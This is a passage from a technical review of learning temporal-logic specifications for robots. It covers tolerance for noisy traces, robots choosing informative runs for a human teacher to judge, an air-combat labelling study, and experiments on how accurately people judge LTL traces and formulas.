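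A correctly labeled trace can still contain errors, for instance because a sensor missed an event. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) replace each recorded trace with the group of all traces that differ from it in at most k facts. With two propositions and k = 1, the group for {a}{b} contains five traces, the original and four variants with one fact changed. At least one trace in the group must satisfy the formula if the recorded trace was accepted, or violate it if the recorded trace was rejected. The learner can also leave up to a share κ of the groups unexplained.

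This protects the target from a misread trace, but it also weakens every rejection. The trace {g}{w} normally eliminates ¬w U g. With k = 1, its group includes {}{w}, where the robot never reaches the goal. The formula rejects that variant, which satisfies the requirement for the group, so it remains a candidate. The groups also grow quickly. A ten-step trace with three propositions has 31 members for k = 1 and 466 for k = 2, and the solver has to evaluate the formula on all of them.

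Fahim and colleagues generated traces from six common rules, altered them at random and compared the learned formulas with the originals. They count five of the six as partly recovered, but none is equivalent to the original:

| Original rule | Learned formula | Error |
|---|---|---|
| G(p → G q) | G(p → q) | Too permissive |
| G ¬q | ¬q | Too permissive |
| F q | q | Too restrictive |
| F p → (¬q U p) | ¬q U p | Too restrictive |
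| F p → (q U p) | q U p | Too restrictive |
| G ¬q ∨ F(q ∧ F p) | (p → q) U q | Both |

In three of the six tests, a MaxSAT learner that had to use propositions named by the user returned the same formula and took no longer. The tolerance κ was between 14% and 25%, which allows a shorter formula to leave many traces unexplained and may account for some of the missing operators. Fahim and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

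They also tried an air-conditioning rule that the cooling must be on at the next step whenever a room is hot and occupied. In three of four tests, their method returned "the cooling is on only when the room is occupied". This formula accepts a run in which the room is hot and occupied but the cooling never comes on.

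## Studies in which people judge whole executions

Few experiments have asked a person to watch a complete run and say whether it was acceptable. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020) report the most direct one in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*. Their robot first learns from demonstrations and then performs its own runs for the teacher to judge, which let the researchers compare the value of a judgement with that of another demonstration.

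### Asking about the run the robot is least sure of

The robot keeps a list of candidate formulas and gives each a probability, using the Bayesian model that favours formulas with more clauses. The probability that a run is acceptable is the total probability of the candidates that accept it. If all the candidates accept a run or all reject it, the robot learns almost nothing from the teacher's verdict, so it looks for a run whose probability of being acceptable is as close as possible to one half.

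In their example, the robot can place a fork, a bowl and a plate, and it has two candidates:

- G ¬fork ∧ F bowl ∧ (¬bowl U plate), with probability 0.3. The robot must never place the fork, must place the bowl at some point, and must not place the bowl until it has placed the plate.
- G ¬fork ∧ F bowl, with probability 0.7. The clause about the plate is missing.

The first formula is the stronger one, so every run that satisfies it also satisfies the second. (Shah and colleagues state this implication backwards at one point, but the rest of their example uses the right direction.)

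| Run | With the plate clause | Without it | Probability of being acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, then bowl | accept | accept | 1 |
| Bowl only | reject | accept | 0.7 |
| Plate only | reject | reject | 0 |
| Fork, then bowl | reject | reject | 0 |

The run that places only the bowl is the most informative of these. If the teacher accepts it, the stronger formula loses most of its support, and if the teacher rejects it, the weaker formula does.

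To find such a run, the robot uses formula progression, as Roy and Huang's learner does, to work out what each candidate still requires after every action. It lists the ways a run can end and picks the ending closest to one half. It then uses reinforcement learning to plan a route there, with a reward of 1 for reaching that ending and −1 for leaving the paths that lead to it.

When no teacher is available, the robot plans a run that satisfies as much of its belief as possible. Here it would place the plate, then the bowl, and not touch the fork. This is safe under both formulas, but the robot would never learn whether the bowl alone is enough.

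With more candidate rules, the bowl-only run would be a less precise test. If the robot also considered a third rule, "place the plate and the bowl in either order", the bowl-only run would violate that rule too, so a rejection wouldn't show whether the teacher objected to the order or to the missing plate. A run that places the bowl and then the plate would distinguish the third rule from the first.

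A label in this model changes the candidates' probabilities without deleting any of them, so a mistaken label doesn't permanently rule out the target, whereas it would with Roy and Huang's learner. Shah and colleagues still assume that the teacher's judgements are always right.

### Chosen queries, random queries and more demonstrations

In the simulation, an agent could visit up to five waypoints and five threats, and the target formula said which waypoints it had to visit, in what order, and which threats it had to avoid. For each target, a program gave the learner two demonstrations. The learner then received between one and six further runs of one kind:

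- **Chosen queries.** The learner performed the run it was least sure about, and the program labelled it.
- **Random queries.** The learner chose its actions at random, and the program labelled the result.
- **More demonstrations.** The program supplied further acceptable runs.

Shah and colleagues repeated this with 200 targets for each number of further runs (1,200 in all). They measured how concentrated the learner's final probabilities were and how similar the candidates were to the target. The similarity of two formulas is the number of clauses they share divided by the number of distinct clauses across both. The two table-setting formulas share two clauses out of three, so their similarity is 0.67. The score for a set of candidates is their average similarity to the target, weighted by probability.

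Chosen queries gave the best match, and their lead grew with the number of runs. Random queries reduced the learner's uncertainty more slowly than the other two methods because random behaviour usually fails in obvious ways. An agent that picks five different places at random from five waypoints and five threats avoids all the threats in only 1 run out of 252. Nearly every plausible formula rejects the other 251, so the labels seldom help the learner distinguish between formulas.

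Demonstrations left the learner about as confident as chosen queries did, but the formulas it learned matched the target less well. Shah and colleagues suggest that several identical demonstrations lead the model to favour an over-constrained formula that they all happen to satisfy. They don't report how many of the errors were extra clauses and how many were missing ones, but their explanation fits the model, in which each demonstration doubles the odds of a formula with one more satisfied clause.

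This error makes the learned specification too strict, so correcting it takes a query answered "acceptable", not a rejected trace. For example, if a demonstrator visits five places in a random order, about five of the ten pairs will appear in the same order in both of the first two demonstrations. The robot can then show the teacher a single run that reverses all five pairs. If the teacher accepts the run, all five unnecessary ordering clauses lose support. If the task did require some of those orders, a rejection would not show which ones.

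A query can also correct a mistake that more demonstrations would reinforce. If every demonstration avoids a harmless zone because it lies far from the route, the learner may wrongly infer that the zone is forbidden. It can check by entering the zone and asking whether that execution is acceptable.

The chosen queries could produce either label, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of rejected traces. Shah and colleagues don't say how many queries the program accepted, so the gain may have come largely from acceptable runs that the demonstrator would never have shown.

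### Teaching a robot to set a table

Shah and colleagues then tested chosen queries with people. A robot arm moved a dinner plate, a small plate, a bowl, a fork and a knife from one table to another, and participants taught it one of two tasks. The first was to place all five objects, with the dinner plate, small plate and bowl in that order. The second was to place the dinner plate and then the bowl, with the fork and knife optional and the small plate not allowed.

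The study recruited 18 people for in-person sessions but lost three to hardware failures. After the pandemic moved the study online, another 12 people controlled the robot remotely. Each of the 27 participants in the analysis gave two demonstrations and judged three queries. The robot then performed three test runs.

| | All five objects | Two required objects |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 6 |
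| Median similarity to the target | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Target was the most probable formula | 14 | 2 |
| Most probable formula was one clause off | 4 | 2 |
| Most probable formula was further off | 3 | 2 |

The robot never set the table incorrectly in the 81 test runs. The median similarity over both tasks was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 0.94. (The introduction to the paper gives an average of 0.86.)

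For 11 of the 27 participants, the robot set the table correctly although its most probable formula was wrong. This was possible because it planned for all its candidate formulas together and, as in the earlier dinner-table study, following an unnecessary order does no harm. The test runs would have exposed a missing requirement only if the robot had happened to violate it, so they are weak evidence that it could judge someone else's work.

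The second task may have been harder because of the optional objects. The correct formula contains no clause about the fork, so the robot has to learn that the fork can be present or absent. If both demonstrations include the fork, the model will tend to require it until the teacher accepts a run without one. But with only six participants, the lower success rate could also be due to chance.

Every participant used chosen queries, so the study can't show whether people would have done as well by giving three more demonstrations. It also doesn't report how many queries participants rejected or whether they misjudged any.

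### An expert's verdicts on air exercises

The supervised model that Shah and colleagues published in 2019 also learned from a person's verdicts, but nobody had selected the runs to be informative. The person, an expert acting as mission commander, reviewed 24 simulated air-combat training exercises, each with 18 friendly aircraft and a varying number of enemies. The expert decided whether each exercise had met three objectives: gaining air superiority, destroying a target within a time window, and losing no more than 25% of the friendly aircraft.

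The learner received a trace of eleven propositions rather than the raw flight data. Experts had helped to define these propositions, which included "the assigned target has been hit" and "the enemy has lost half its aircraft". Shah and colleagues trained the learner on 18 exercises and tested it on the other six, then rotated the groups until they had tested every exercise once. For comparison, they trained four recurrent neural networks, a standard kind of classifier for sequences.

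Shah and colleagues report a weighted F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each verdict and averages the results, weighted by how common each verdict is. All four networks had the same scores, which match those of a classifier that always gives the more common verdict, and they did observe the networks doing this. From this, we can work out how many verdicts each method got right.

| Objective | Networks: F1 | Networks: correct out of 24 | Learned formulas: F1 | Learned formulas: correct out of 24 |
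|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air superiority | 0.533 | 16 | 0.674 | 16 |
| Target destroyed in time | 0.533 | 16 | 0.712 | 17 |
| Losses of at most 25% | 0.481 | 15 | 0.877 | 21 |

*(Learned formulas with prior 2. The counts follow from the F1 scores.)*

The formulas were clearly better than the networks only on the third objective. On air superiority, they got no more verdicts right than always guessing the more common verdict would have. Their F1 score was higher than the networks' because they correctly classified some of the exercises with the less common verdict, all of which the networks misclassified.

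The third objective is the simplest, since one of the eleven propositions states it directly. When Shah and colleagues trained the model on all 24 exercises, its best formula for this objective contained the right clause. It also required that nobody fire on the strike aircraft, that the enemy lose 75% of its fighters, and that the strike aircraft release their weapons. None of these conditions concerns limiting losses. Shah and colleagues say the model included the last two because they often accompanied success.

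The sample contained at least nine successes and nine failures on this objective, so a shortage of failures doesn't explain the extra clauses. A failed exercise can't remove them, because the formula rejects it with or without them. The learner needed an exercise labelled a success in which losses were few and the strike aircraft never released their weapons, and the sample had none. A learner that could choose its exercises might have selected one.

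All of these labels come from one expert. A second commander might have disagreed about some of the exercises, particularly about air superiority, which is harder to define than a percentage of aircraft lost.

### How reliably people judge traces

When people judge a robot's run against a goal they have in mind, it is hard to tell when they are wrong. Researchers have measured how accurately people decide whether a short trace satisfies a given formula, a related task with a definite answer.

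Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues collected 728 such answers for *Little Tricky Logic* (2022). They identified specific misunderstandings in 64 of 513 answers from one group of students (12%), 14 of 99 from a second group (14%), and 4 of 116 from researchers who had used LTL before (3%). About 60% of these mistakes concerned "until". The most common was to think that "red until blue" can be true even if blue never comes on. Someone who makes this mistake with ¬w U g would accept {}{}, the run in which the robot stays dry and never arrives.

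The later survey by Greenman and colleagues, which covers finite traces as well, allows a comparison between judging traces and working with formulas:

| Group | Wrong when judging a trace | Wrong when describing a formula | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in an LTLf course, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Students in an LTLf course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Attendees of a research symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
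| Embedded-systems students, before the LTL lecture | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| The same course, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The questions varied between groups, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but in every row judging a trace was much easier than writing a formula. This supports the idea behind membership queries, that people can label examples of a rule they would struggle to write down.

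The labels may still be too inaccurate for a learner that treats each one as final, as Roy and Huang's does. If people made independent mistakes at the symposium's rate of 8%, only about a quarter of that learner's 16-label sessions would be free of mistakes. At the LTLf students' error rates, between 64% and 74% of sessions would be.

Someone who judges a robot doesn't have to decode a formula, so they may do better than the survey respondents did. They may also do worse, because the respondents had no time limit and saw traces of only a few steps, and a violation is easier to miss in the middle of a long run.

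In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) reanalysed the 2022 data and found signs that people had more trouble with traces that violated the formula than with traces that satisfied it. If people who watch robots have the same bias, their errors will tend to be false acceptances, where they approve an execution that breaks the rule. These errors push a learner towards rules that are too loose. The learner would also get fewer rejected traces than it should, and failures to show it are usually hard to find already.

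Siu and colleagues found a stronger form of this bias when people judged formulas instead of traces. They showed 62 people a starting position in a game of capture the flag and a specification in signal temporal logic, then asked whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. Participants were right 45% of the time on average. They did fairly well on valid specifications, but when a specification allowed a loss, they were wrong more than half the time.

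Participants tended to miss that a specification allowed a loss. Such a specification is overly permissive, which is the kind of error that rejected traces can remove. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Those who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

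Rewriting the formula in English or as a decision tree made no significant difference to accuracy, but other representations may work better. *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic* (Czepa and Zdun, 2020) reports two controlled experiments with 216 participants, who understood property specification patterns, ready-made templates for common rules, better than LTL. These templates may have helped when the English versions in the game did not because a template names the whole relationship between events, whereas the English versions translated each symbol separately.

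For a learner, these results favour showing people runs over asking them to approve a formula. Siu and colleagues suggest combining the two by displaying example executions next to the specification. To catch formulas that are too permissive, the examples should include doubtful-looking runs that the formula accepts, such as one where a robot reaches its goal and then drives onto wet floor.

Recent studies with people have mostly collected other kinds of feedback. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), 26 participants taught a robot through demonstrations, starting with ten successful ones they thought would help it most. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), 12 participants compared a robot's movement with the intended one and described the correction in words. They watched the movements in simulation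 because some of the methods moved the arm too erratically to be safe. The competing methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features, much as the air-exercise formulas accumulated irrelevant clauses. Roy and Huang plan a study with human users, which could measure how often people mislabel the traces a temporal-logic learner chooses.
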